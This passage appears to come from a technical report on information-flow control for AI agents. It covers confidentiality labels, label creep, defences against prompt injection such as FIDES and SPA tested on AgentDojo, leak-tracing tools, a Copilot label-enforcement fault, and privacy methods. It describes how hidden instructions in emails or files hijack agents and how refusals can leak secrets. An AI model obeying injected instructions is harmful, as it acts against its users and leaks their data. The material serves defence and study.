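If an agent summarises an Internal market report and a Confidential price list, the summary's label is Internal ⊔ Confidential = Confidential. A Restricted label would also protect both sources, but it would shut out people who are allowed to read both, so the rule is to use the lowest safe label.

A label can also be a set of permitted readers. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla may read a budget, while Ben, Carla and David may read a hiring plan. Fewer readers means a more restrictive label, so the join is the intersection of the two sets:

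{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

Anna is not allowed to read the summary because it could contain figures from the hiring plan. Sensitivity levels would not enforce this restriction. If both files were Confidential, the summary would be Confidential too, and anyone cleared for that level could open it. With reader sets, the harness can also check an email by confirming that every recipient belongs to the set. If two sources have no reader in common, nobody may read the summary until someone with authority declassifies it.

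The same mathematics applies to trust. Data from the public web can be labelled "untrusted", and anything derived from it gets the same label. Tracking trust matters for agents because of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions to the model in a web page, email or file.

### Why a model is hard to track through

In an ordinary program, a line of code may calculate a total from a price and a quantity. The total takes the join of the labels on the price and quantity, and tracking software can ignore everything else in memory. A language model has no such line of code. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in the text, draws at least a little on every part of the input. A summary that contains no salary figures may still depend on the salary list, for example if the list led the model to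 call one office "expensive".

The safe assumption is that every input affected every word of the output, so the output takes the join of all the input labels. Because the harness sends the model the whole conversation at every turn, everything the agent writes after reading a Restricted file is also labeled Restricted, even text unrelated to the file. This is called *label creep*.

With reader sets, fewer people are allowed to read a summary as the agent draws on more files. Suppose a department has 50 people and each file is open to a random 40 of them. After an agent has read ten files, only about five people would be allowed to read its summary, and after 20 files there may well be nobody.

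### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, propose a harness design called FIDES that keeps restrictive data out of the conversation until the model needs it. All of them work at Microsoft. One of their examples is a request to read the three latest emails and, if one of them asks for a meeting, to add it to the calendar. FIDES would handle it as follows:

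1. The user's request enters the conversation with the least restrictive label, trusted and public.
2. The agent calls the email tool. The contents of the emails are untrusted, so adding them would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The harness stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model asks a second, quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The quarantined model can read the variable but has no tools, and the harness restricts its answer to yes or no.
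4. The main model reads the answer. It still comes from untrusted data, but its label also records that it is only a yes or no. A policy can accept this, because one bit is too small to carry an attacker's instructions.
5. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable. The main model requests a calendar entry with this variable as an argument, without reading its contents.
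6. Before the calendar tool runs, the harness checks the labels of the request and of each argument against the policy. If they break the policy, the call doesn't run.

Costa and colleagues give two main policies. A tool call with important consequences must be based on trusted data, and a tool may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The harness can enforce both without relying on the model's judgement.

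FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attackers' instructions hidden in the data. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. With checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, although the benchmark's own scoring still counted a few, partly because it treated some blocked calls as successful attacks. When FIDES ran with its checks switched off, 21 attacks succeeded, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself.

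Variables helped the agent complete more tasks under the checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version completed when there was no attack.

| Version | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Across the four environments, the checks cut the ordinary agent's average success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only part of the loss, reaching 50%. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from about 8 percentage points to 16. Current models would probably handle the variables even better. But some failures are intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file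 is untrusted.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. They also created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so the experiment shows more about prompt injection than about protecting confidential data in summaries.

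FIDES also tracks only *explicit flows*, in which data passes into a tool call. In an *implicit flow*, the data influences whether the agent makes the call. If the briefing agent emailed the company doctor only when a survey comment mentioned an illness, even a blank email would disclose the illness. Costa and colleagues concede that someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may learn something from it. Preventing this entirely would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads something secret.

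*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack. An outsider asks an agent to clean up a list that mixes real and invented records about someone. The agent refuses to delete some entries, and the refusals reveal which records are real.

### Tracing which inputs mattered

The most direct remedy for label creep is to find out which inputs the model used and ignore the labels of the rest. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for a subset of the inputs that can produce a comparable answer. The software then regenerates the answer from this subset alone and gives it the join of the subset's labels, which is the least restrictive label that covers them all. In more than 85% of cases in the agent experiments, this produced a less restrictive label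 than asking a model to predict the right one.

Generating the answer again without the Restricted salary list is a sensible precaution, because no salary can then pass from the list into the new answer. The choice of which inputs to leave out may still depend on their contents, but that choice should reveal far less about them than a summary would.

Sightline, a tool by Xu and colleagues, avoids the second generation by running the recorded text through a model once. It measures how strongly the output draws on each input and uses labelled examples to learn which of these connections amount to real use. An input counts as used if the output visibly reflects its content or a decision based on it. Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on 19,672 pairs of inputs and outputs from open-source programs. When set to miss about 1% of real flows, it removed 44% to 66% of the labels that the cautious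 rule would have spread unnecessarily, and took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. In an agent, it removed about half of these unnecessary labels.

Only 12% to 14% of the inputs in these programs had no effect on the output, which limits what any tracing method can achieve. Most labels spread because the model used the data. An agent's long conversation probably contains more unused material than a program's short prompt, but even perfect tracing would leave a good deal of label creep.

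A 1% miss rate also compounds over successive model calls. If information passes through 20 calls in a row and the misses are independent, it loses its label about 18% of the time. The 1% is an average over calls that resemble those Xu and colleagues used for calibration, so an attacker who can choose unusual inputs may cause misses more often.

Xu and colleagues prove that a weak signal cannot rule out information flow. One common test removes an input and checks whether the output changes, but it fails when two inputs contain the same content. In the staffing briefing, both the directory and the calendar list employees by name. Removing either one might leave an employee's name in the briefing because the model can still read it in the other, and a careless tester would then conclude that neither source supplied it.

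Other methods measure how much a small change in the input would alter the output probabilities. These signals contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it chose. If the model gave a name a probability of 99.9%, this factor shrinks the signal to a thousandth, even if the name came straight from the data. Probabilities near 100% are common; for one in five outputs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, all the alternatives together had a probability below 1%.

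### Checking the whole plan first

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids a growing conversation label by making the model write its whole plan before any tool runs. The plan uses a small language with six kinds of step, such as calling a tool, asking a quarantined model to process text, or choosing between two branches. A checker then calculates the label each result would have. If any tool call would break the policy, the agent does nothing. Otherwise, ordinary software carries out the plan, and the model cannot change it.

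Each result has its own label, so opening a Restricted file doesn't make an unrelated message Restricted. A summary's label is the join of its inputs' labels, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. The checker also covers implicit flows that FIDES leaves out, since any step inside a branch takes on the label of the condition that led to it. If the plan emails the doctor only when a comment mentions an illness, the email is at least as restricted as the comment.

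SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. When the agent saves a result, the harness stores the label with the result, and the model that plans the next request receives only a description of the result. An untrusted bank account number saved on Monday is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, when the user asks the agent to pay the bill.

The checks reduced attack success from 0.4% to 0.0% on AgentDojo and from 0.3% to 0.2% on Girrens and Wang's extended version, which has several linked requests. Two of the remaining successful attacks occurred in runs where the checker had rejected the plan. But the checks also made the agent less useful. On AgentDojo, it completed 29.0% of tasks with them and 53.0% without, and on the extended version 35.3% with them and 62.5% without. The checker rejected about 53% of plans on AgentDojo, usually because untrusted data would have reached a tool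 that required trusted data.

In these tests, planning first had already stopped nearly all the attacks, and adding label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half while improving security very little. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks barely tested delayed threats, where stored labels should matter most. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. A better model might complete more tasks, but the same flows would still be forbidden.

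The agent also can't change its plan in response to what it reads. This is tolerable for a weekly briefing with fixed sources, but not for an investigation in which one document leads to the next.

### Graded labels and exceptions

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls tracking labels through a model an open problem. It proposes, among other things, replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that show how much information about each source the output contains. A label might then show that a summary contains a great deal from a press release and almost nothing from a salary list, and a policy could ignore amounts below a threshold. *GIF* (2026) develops such a measure, based on how much small changes to a passage would shift the model's output.

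However, the amount of information is a poor guide to harm. Whether a named employee is ill takes only one bit to convey, and a threshold high enough to reduce label creep noticeably might let that bit through without a label. Xu and colleagues also include *GIF*'s measure among those that weaken when the model is confident. It could therefore be weakest when the model is most confident about whom a comment describes.

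Companies often have good reasons to release part of a restricted source, such as the average number of sick days in a large office, and some of these exceptions require a decision about the particular text. Shim and colleagues' system, FlowSeal, labels sensitive records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share data. When the labels alone aren't enough to decide whether to allow an attempt, FlowSeal has a separate model compare the proposed text with the protected records. This model doesn't see the agent's conversation, so an outsider can't influence it by presenting a request for secrets as routine teamwork.

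Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal let through between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. It completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The final decision still depends on a model's judgement, but the agent can't skip the check. The check works only if someone has already marked the relevant record as sensitive.

### Reconstructing flows from the log

A company can also let the agent work normally and use the audit trail to trace the data afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system designed to do this. It reads a log of tool calls, results, memory operations and the model's written reasoning. From this log, it builds a graph of how data from untrusted sources could have reached actions such as sending an email, then looks for evidence that it did.

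The software starts with the simplest check, which is to plant a unique code in the text a tool returns and see whether the code appears in the email. It also looks for copied passages. If it finds none, it compares the meaning of the two texts by turning each into a list of numbers (an embedding) and measuring how close the lists are. For long documents, it also compares short sections, because a page of unrelated text can hide one important paragraph.

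Data can also influence an action without appearing in it. To detect this, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and has a model predict whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model predicts that the agent would not have, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the action. NeuroTaint does not rerun the agent to check this prediction, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate.

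NeuroTaint can also follow data across sessions, because it saves information about the source with each note the agent stores. If the agent reads a financial forecast on Monday and uses its notes for a report on Thursday, the graph connects the report to the forecast. Without this connection, an investigator with just Thursday's log would see only that the agent had read its own notes.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 of their own scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Data reached the action in half of them. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. F1 combines precision (the share of reported flows that are real) with recall (the share of real flows that are reported). NeuroTaint missed 13 flows and raised 16 false alarms. In ten of the misses, the evidence based on meaning had become too faint, mostly after repeated paraphrasing.

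The comparison is unfair to FIDES, which is meant instead to block dangerous calls before they happen. By design, it treats data as having flowed wherever a path exists, and this benchmark counts that as a false alarm whenever the agent didn't use the data. FIDES also reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how Cai and colleagues adapted it. On two older benchmarks that measure unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

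Recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, partly because the stronger model refused some of the attacks. The benchmark still counted a flow in those cases, even though there was none to find.

NeuroTaint adds only about a quarter of a second per run, but it needs a log with the full text of results and arguments, which many companies don't keep. In the briefing case, it could help establish that the survey, the directory and the calendar all contributed to the email, but not how sensitive the email was.

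### Labels in Word, Outlook and Teams

Office software uses a much simpler version of these ideas. Copilot passes on the highest-priority label among its sources, which is the join for ranked levels. According to Microsoft, it does this in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. The inherited label replaces a lower label, even one that a person chose, but never a higher one. If Copilot can't apply the label, for example because the user doesn't have permission to change the document's label, it doesn't add the text to the document.

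Microsoft also lets users replace an inherited label, or remove it if their company doesn't require one. Users need this freedom because the join is sometimes too strict, but it means the label on a finished document may reflect only its last editor's judgment.

Inheritance also requires a label that Copilot can read, and Microsoft's documentation lists several places where it can't:

- If a company labels a whole Teams workspace Confidential, the messages in it don't inherit that label, so a summary of them won't either.
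- Copilot doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats.
- The label on a meeting invitation covers the text but not the time or the participants.
- Copilot Chat ignores labels on data from connected outside systems.

The exception for invitations is awkward because a meeting's participants may be its most sensitive detail. A calendar that shows the chief executive meeting a competitor's lawyers three times in a week reveals a lot, even if it doesn't include the agendas.

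Channel Agent, an assistant for group conversations in Teams, checks whether the person asking is allowed to read a file, but not whether everyone else in the channel is. It warns the person asking, but it can still summarise a file for people who aren't allowed to open it. Under the reader-set rule, the answer could go only to a channel where every member is allowed to read every source.

### The Copilot fault of January 2026

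Companies can also set a policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with a particular label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how this should work, using a Confidential email about an invented Project Bunny. When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents.

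In January 2026, the policy failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot Chat summarised them despite their Confidential labels. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Other folders seem to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent messages often include earlier messages in the thread. TechInformed reports that the public notices didn't say when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed.

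The emails had the right labels throughout, but the software didn't act on them in two of the places where it found data. A label protects information only if the software checks it on every route to the model. Office365ITPros notes that testing the Sent Items folder looks easy, and a company could send itself a labelled email and ask Copilot about it. To find out which emails Copilot had already summarised, the company would need Copilot's audit log, which has also had gaps.

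The harm was probably limited, because the folders belonged to the users who requested the summaries. But Copilot was processing text that the company had set it to exclude, and users could paste the summaries into new documents.

### Three Internal sources

None of these failures occurred in the staffing briefing. All three sources had labels, and the harness could have carried them through perfectly. The result would have been:

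Internal ⊔ Internal ⊔ Internal = Internal

Reader sets lead to the same result. All 10,000 employees may read each source, so the intersection is all 10,000, including the 640 managers. If the company trusts its own staff files, FIDES would approve the email. SPA would approve the plan before the agent opened any files. Better tracing wouldn't help either, because the label would still be Internal if an unused source were left out.

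*Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a practitioner's article on label inheritance, raises the same problem with Microsoft's product, which is that the highest label among several files may not fit their combined content.

Suppose the agent writes two summaries of the same three files. One gives the number of employees in each office, and the other names the colleague who is ill. Any rule that calculates a label from the source labels alone, including the join, must give both summaries the same label. If that label is Internal, the company discloses the colleague's illness to 640 managers, and if it's Restricted, hardly anyone can read the headcount. Telling the two summaries apart requires checking what each one reveals.

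## How can the added sensitivity of a combination be detected and tracked?

Source labels can't distinguish a headcount from a briefing that names a sick colleague, so the company needs a way to judge what its agents' texts reveal and to keep track of what earlier texts revealed. Lahjouji and Colaco treat what a reader can infer from a single release as a separate problem from leakage that builds up over several steps, sessions or agents.

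### Writing the dangerous combinations down

A security classification guide is a set of rules for how government staff label information about a particular subject. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is the current manual for officials who write these guides. A guide must identify the specific items, elements or categories that need protection, according to STIG Viewer (2025), a site that republishes the department's security checks. A guide can also list a combination, such as a ship's name together with its sailing date.

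The staffing company could write such a rule in two ways:

- Any text from a run that read the staff survey, the staff directory and the starting dates is Restricted.
- Any text that links a named employee to an illness is Restricted.

Software can apply the rule about sources automatically, because the audit trail lists what the agent read. But this rule has the same flaw as the join, since it would also restrict a headcount drawn from the same three files. There are also too many combinations to review, since a company with 100 sources has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three. The rule about illness is better because it covers every way of learning the same fact, including ways nobody foresaw, but a person or a model has to read each text to apply it.

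Each rule catches only the cases its author thought of, and neither would stop a briefing that reveals a planned office closure. In Federal News Network's 2024 article *Navy explores generative AI to automate security classification*, David Broyles of the Center for Naval Analyses points out that guides tend to specify what needs protection without explaining why. An explanation would help readers handle unlisted cases. If the guide explained that employees answer the survey on a promise of anonymity, a reader would also know not to name the author of a complaint about a supervisor.

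Giving a model a list of combinations does little by itself. When Patil and colleagues gave their answering agents such a list, the share of harmful attempts that failed rose by at most 5.4 percentage points.

### Limiting what one agent may combine

Another approach is to stop the agent from reading the sources together. Financial firms bar a market analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans from advising its competitor. Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989) turned this practice into a rule that software can enforce. In their model, each file belongs to a company's dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a dataset they have already opened, or to a class in which they have opened nothing.

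For example, a new analyst may open Oil Company A's files and then Bank A's, because oil companies and banks are in different classes. The system will then refuse a request for Oil Company B's files. If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the system would refuse Oil Company A's files instead. The files and their labels are the same in both cases, so the system can decide only if it keeps a record of who has opened what. A manager also needs this record when choosing someone to take over a sick colleague's client, because the replacement may already have seen a competitor's files.

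Brewer and Nash argued that military-style labels couldn't properly express the Chinese Wall policy, but Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (1992) sets out a way to enforce it with a lattice.

The staffing company could put the survey and the directory in one conflict class. An agent that had read the survey then couldn't open the directory. It could still read the starting dates, but those would leave about 400 other employees who fit the comment. This rule would have prevented the disclosure without anyone having to judge a text. But no single agent could write a briefing that used both sources. If five sources all conflicted with one another, the company would need at least five agents to read them.

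Brewer and Nash let information cross the wall if someone first disguises its source. For example, a separate agent could pass on survey averages. They note that this requires enough data to keep readers from inferring the source, but they assume that such disguise is possible and set the problem of inference aside. Their assumption is reasonable for an average over 500 people but poor for a single comment.

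Brewer and Nash also insist that the rule apply to the person, not to each program the person runs. Otherwise, an analyst could open both oil companies' files by using two programs. An agent system has the same flaw if every session starts with an empty history. The delegation chain in the audit trail lets the harness connect all the sessions and sub-agents that work for the same person.

Memory can let information bypass the separation between tasks or sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when an agent's private note moves into shared memory, another agent may gain access to evidence from a different task. MemJoin, a benchmark in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), tests for privacy risks that arise across sessions.

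Brewer and Nash foresaw a similar problem, in which one analyst copies Oil Company A's information into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B can read it. Their remedy bars anyone who can read one company's undisguised information from writing to another company's files. An analyst with two clients could read both clients' files but write to neither. Agents need a milder rule. The harness could treat reading a note as opening its sources, since some of the memory systems in the survey store a note's source and sensitivity with it.

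### Refusing the answer that completes the picture

*Query auditing* controls what a system answers rather than what an agent reads. A program records every question and answer, and checks whether the next answer would reveal a protected value when combined with earlier ones. For example, it could release the total of 31 sick days for an office of 20 people, then refuse to give the total for everyone except the office manager, because subtracting the second total from the first would reveal the manager's sick days.

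Shmatikov's *Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides, distinguishes two kinds of auditing. Offline auditing checks a collection of past answers and finds disclosures after they happen. Online auditing checks each answer before releasing it, which can prevent disclosure. But it has to refuse some questions, and the refusals can themselves reveal secrets.

The slides credit an example of this to the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In a company, the figures might be the changes in three salespeople's sales last year, which can be positive or negative. A user asks for the total and learns that it is 15. The user then asks for the highest of the three figures, and the auditor refuses because the answer would reveal somebody's result. The highest figure can't be below 5, since the average is 5. If it were above 5, the answer would leave many possibilities open for each salesperson,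 and the auditor would have no reason to refuse. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that the highest figure is exactly 5, which means all three figures are 5.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes a method of the same name that solves this by deciding whether to answer without using the secret data. The auditor uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user already has. It refuses if any figures consistent with the earlier answers would make the new answer revealing. Results of 5, 5 and 5 would do so, so it refuses to give the highest figure even if the real results are 9, 4 and 2. The user could have predicted the refusal and so learns nothing from it.

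As a result, the auditor refuses many harmless questions. With results of 9, 4 and 2, it could safely have given the highest figure. The problem is worse for data with a fixed minimum or maximum. Nobody can have fewer than zero sick days, so a total of zero would reveal everyone's record. An auditor that allowed no risk of disclosure would have to refuse even the first total, so a usable one must allow a small risk. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another way to keep refusals from revealing information, which also works for mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations.

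Query auditing suits databases because each answer is an equation about known data, but an auditor can't calculate how much a paragraph about staff morale adds to what has already been disclosed. An agent's refusals can reveal information, just as a database's can. If an agent answers "no absences" for healthy colleagues but declines to discuss the sick one, it has disclosed the illness. It should therefore refuse all questions about a named colleague's health, whatever the records contain.

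### Keeping a numerical account

The company could also use *quantitative information flow* to measure each disclosure in bits, and stop when the total gets too high. After one report revealed the survey author's office and another revealed the profession, the total would be about 10 of the 13.3 bits needed to identify the author. A third report revealing the starting month would push the total over that limit, so the software would withhold it.

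However, adding up the bits from each release can be badly wrong. For the two sick-day totals, the software would record two small amounts, although together the totals reveal the office manager's exact figure. The software has to calculate what all the releases reveal jointly, which requires the probability of each possible output for each possible secret. These probabilities are available for totals and tables, but a model can phrase a summary in countless ways, and nobody knows how likely each wording would be if the secret were different.

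*Differential privacy* limits disclosure through the method that produces a release. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results. A method M is ε-differentially private if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

With a small ε, one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. The usual method is to add random noise. For a count, such as the number of employees on sick leave, the average size of the noise is 1/ε, so with ε = 0.1 the published count is off by ten on average. This hardly matters for a company of 10,000 people but makes the count useless for a team of twelve.

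Under a rule called basic composition, the ε values of separate releases also add up, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of at most 1. Suppose a manager knows every other employee's record and thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain colleague was on sick leave. One release could raise this estimate to at most 10.9%, and ten could raise it to at most 23%, however the manager combines them.

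Repeated releases eventually use up the privacy budget. Weekly releases at ε = 0.1 add up to 5.2 over a year, by which time the manager's estimate could rise from 10% to 95%. More precise accounting can prove a lower total for the same releases. This matters because the strength of the guarantee corresponds directly to the amount of noise, as Zhu explains in *Making Differential Privacy Practical via Modern Privacy Accountings and Data-adaptive Analysis*.

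An ordinary AI summary has no such guarantee. The model chooses its words partly at random, but that randomness isn't calibrated to hide any one person's record. If a summary quotes the survey comment, the same text would have been almost impossible without that comment in the data, so ε would have to be enormous. Differential privacy also protects individuals, not secrets about the whole company such as a planned closure. The company could use differential privacy for the numbers in a briefing but not for the text.

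### Asking another model what it can infer

An inference test works on ordinary text. A second model receives a draft and everything its recipients have already seen, then tries to infer protected facts. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) uses this method to measure leakage from an agent's accumulated records. Each simulated user has 24 attributes, and the score is the share that a model infers correctly from the full record.

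To test the staffing briefing, the harness could ask the second model twice whether it can link any employee to an illness, first with only the earlier texts and then with the briefing as well. If the model can name someone only the second time, the briefing has added the sensitive link. The test should run outside the agent's conversation, as the release check does in Shim and colleagues' FlowSeal.

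Gurung and colleagues built a similar comparison into the training of research agents, to reduce what their web queries reveal. A classifier estimates the probability P that an adversary could recover a private fact from a set of queries. If w is a new batch of queries and W is the recent history including that batch, the penalty for what the batch adds is:

max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

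Suppose the earlier queries score 0.4 and the new batch raises the score to 0.9. The penalty is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, even if the new batch alone would score only 0.2. If the earlier queries already scored 0.85, the penalty is only 0.05, because the new batch added little. The training also calculates a penalty for what each batch reveals alone, and applies the larger of the two.

This privacy-aware training reduced Qwen3-4B's leakage rate from 34.0% to 6.5%, while the share of chains it solved rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. The model leaked less even though it sent more web queries, 5.1 per chain compared with 3.8 before. Only 16.8% of the queries named the company, down from 42.9%, and 5.3% included a percentage, down from 17.3%. When a filter also removed every name from the queries, leakage fell to 1.1%, but the model solved only 52.6% of the chains.

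On a sample of 100 chains, a stronger adversary, Claude Opus 4.7, recovered private information from 14.3% of the trained agent's runs, compared with 7.3% for the model whose judgements had guided the training. The agent may have learned partly to avoid what that particular model detects. Most of the improvement seems real, though, because the rate for Opus was 52.0% before the training. The experiments covered only small models in one harness.

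The classifier also had a list of the private facts it was supposed to protect. A company rarely has a complete list of what its files could reveal together, so it would have to ask open questions as well as specific ones, such as "What does this text let you conclude about any named person?"

A successful inference is good evidence that a text is sensitive, but a failed one does not show that the text is safe, because a better model or a colleague with personal knowledge might succeed. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding a leak from certifying that there is none. Its experiments plant fictitious 16-character secrets in models and measure what a limited number of queries misses. The staffing company could similarly plant revealing combinations in test briefings and count how many the second model finds.

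Even an imperfect inference test is better than a search for forbidden words. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes cases in which an agent removed a protected fact but left enough context for the recipient to infer it. These cases were less common than direct disclosures, but a word filter would have missed them.

### Predicting the label from the text

A model can also learn to predict a text's label from examples. The 2024 dataset *DISC*, by Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, contains 2,450 now-public US government documents with their original classifications. The best classifiers separated classified from unclassified documents with an F1 score of 0.98.

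Assigning the exact level is harder. *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (Gelbard and Hamilton, 2025) used the same dataset and reported an average F1 score of 0.75 across the levels for its best model. That model recognised just over 70% of Top Secret documents and labelled the rest too low. DISC has only 146 Top Secret documents to learn from. Gelbard and Hamilton also warn that old classification markings can remain in the text, so a classifier may be using those markings rather than the content. Current models would probably do better than those in either study.

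Both studies label each document separately, so they don't test whether a classifier notices what several documents reveal together. Bass and colleagues do include the aggregation problem in their formal model. If δ is the label, then:

δ(document) ≥ the highest δ(paragraph) in the document

The highest label among the parts is therefore only a minimum. This suggests that any automated check should be allowed to raise a label above the join of the sources, but only an authorised person should be allowed to lower it.

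### How reliable are human reviewers?

A person can notice a connection that no rule or test anticipated, but the little evidence available suggests that people judge sensitivity inconsistently. Bass and colleagues describe a text about Taiwan's air defences that their classifier marked as classified, although the archive listed it as unclassified. After an internet search, they agreed with the classifier and concluded that people classify documents inconsistently. One case is weak support for such a broad conclusion, but Gelbard and Hamilton also caution that the human labels in the dataset are uncertain.

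Anthropic's test of permission requests is stronger evidence, since the testers stopped only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. A reviewer who sees hundreds of harmless briefings could easily fall into the same habit of approving them, although judging a document is different from approving a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats such failures as normal and recommends designing security systems on the assumption that people will misunderstand prompts and misconfigure rules.

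Review also takes a lot of time. Gelbard and Hamilton write that manual classification takes millions of working hours a year in the US government. If the staffing company's agents produced 1,000 texts a week and each review took ten minutes, the company would need more than four full-time reviewers. It would do better to have people review only the texts that the inference test flags, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what the test misses.

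The company could measure consistency by having two reviewers label the same texts independently. High agreement wouldn't show that the labels are correct, because if 98 of 100 texts are harmless, two reviewers who approve everything agree every time and miss both sensitive ones. The sample should include some planted sensitive combinations to test for this. Reviewers also need to see what the recipients received earlier, because a briefing that names nobody may look harmless to a reviewer who has forgotten last month's briefing.

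### A ledger for the staffing briefing

These methods work best together, and most of them need the same record of past disclosures. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes that an AI service keep user data confidential until a ledger has recorded the exact contents of a disclosure, its recipient and the stated reason. The affected user can inspect the entry, but the service doesn't wait for a reply, so that agents can keep working while users are offline. The ledger would therefore record an unwanted disclosure without preventing it. The staffing company can wait for a reply, since managers lose nothing if a weekly briefing arrives an hour late.

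The table shows what the company's ledger might have contained if it had held the briefing for review.

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Staff survey, staff directory and starting dates, with versions | Audit trail: input references |
| Text | Reference to the stored draft | Audit trail: arguments of the email call |
| Recipients | The 640 managers on the list that morning | Audit trail: arguments of the email call |
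| Past disclosures | A list of March's new employees, sent to the same managers in April | Earlier ledger entries |
| Computed label | Internal | Join of the source labels in the audit trail |
| Reassessed label | Restricted, because the text links a named employee to an illness | Inference test and the company's written rule |
| Reviewer | A personnel officer, who confirmed the label and stopped the email | The officer's decision, which then goes into the audit trail |

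The audit trail supplies the sources, text and recipients directly, and the computed label is derived from it. If the agent read the directory through an unlogged script, both the source list and the computed label could be wrong. The reassessed label is a new judgement, so the ledger should record which model or person made it and why.

The entry for past disclosures shows why checking each text separately isn't enough. After the reviewer stops the email, the agent might remove the author's name but keep the comment and the author's office, profession and starting month. If the April list included the author and gave each new employee's office and profession, any manager could still look up the name. An inference test that included the April list could catch this, while a test of the draft alone would probably miss it.

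A record of disclosures also helps a system label information that comes back to it. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), an agent gives an airline a user's passport number and later asks the airline for a confirmation. The system checks its disclosure log and labels the airline's reply as possibly containing the number. Similarly, if the staffing agent sent survey comments to an outside translation service, the harness should treat whatever the service returns as survey data.

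The software has to check the ledger before each message, because an agent can disclose a lot early in a conversation. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 runs of up to 20 turns. Agents disclosed 311 protected values for the first time through their behaviour, 188 of them in the first three turns. A check at the end of the day would have been too late to prevent these disclosures. Another 69 came after the tenth turn, so checking only the start of a conversation would also miss many.

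### Recipients who pool what they know

The ledger records what each person received, but not what they tell one another. Suppose one manager receives the comment without a name and another receives the list of new employees. Separate accounts for the two managers would show that neither can identify the comment's author alone, but they could do so by sharing what they received. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) acknowledges that even authorised recipients may copy information, combine it with other sources and keep it indefinitely. Brewer and Nash's system has the same limitation, since it records only what a user has opened on that system.

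The company could treat all 640 managers as a single recipient, which would catch combinations within the group. But the ledger would then count anything one manager has received as known to all of them, so the larger the group, the more new texts it would hold back. Treating all 10,000 employees as one recipient might stop almost every briefing that mentions a person, much as label creep does.

Differential privacy handles pooling better because its total privacy loss covers any number of people who combine their releases, as long as every release is counted. For ordinary text, a workable compromise is to group people who regularly work together and treat anything published as known to everyone. The ledger would still omit what people know from other sources.

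## What may the log contain, who may read it and how long must it be kept?

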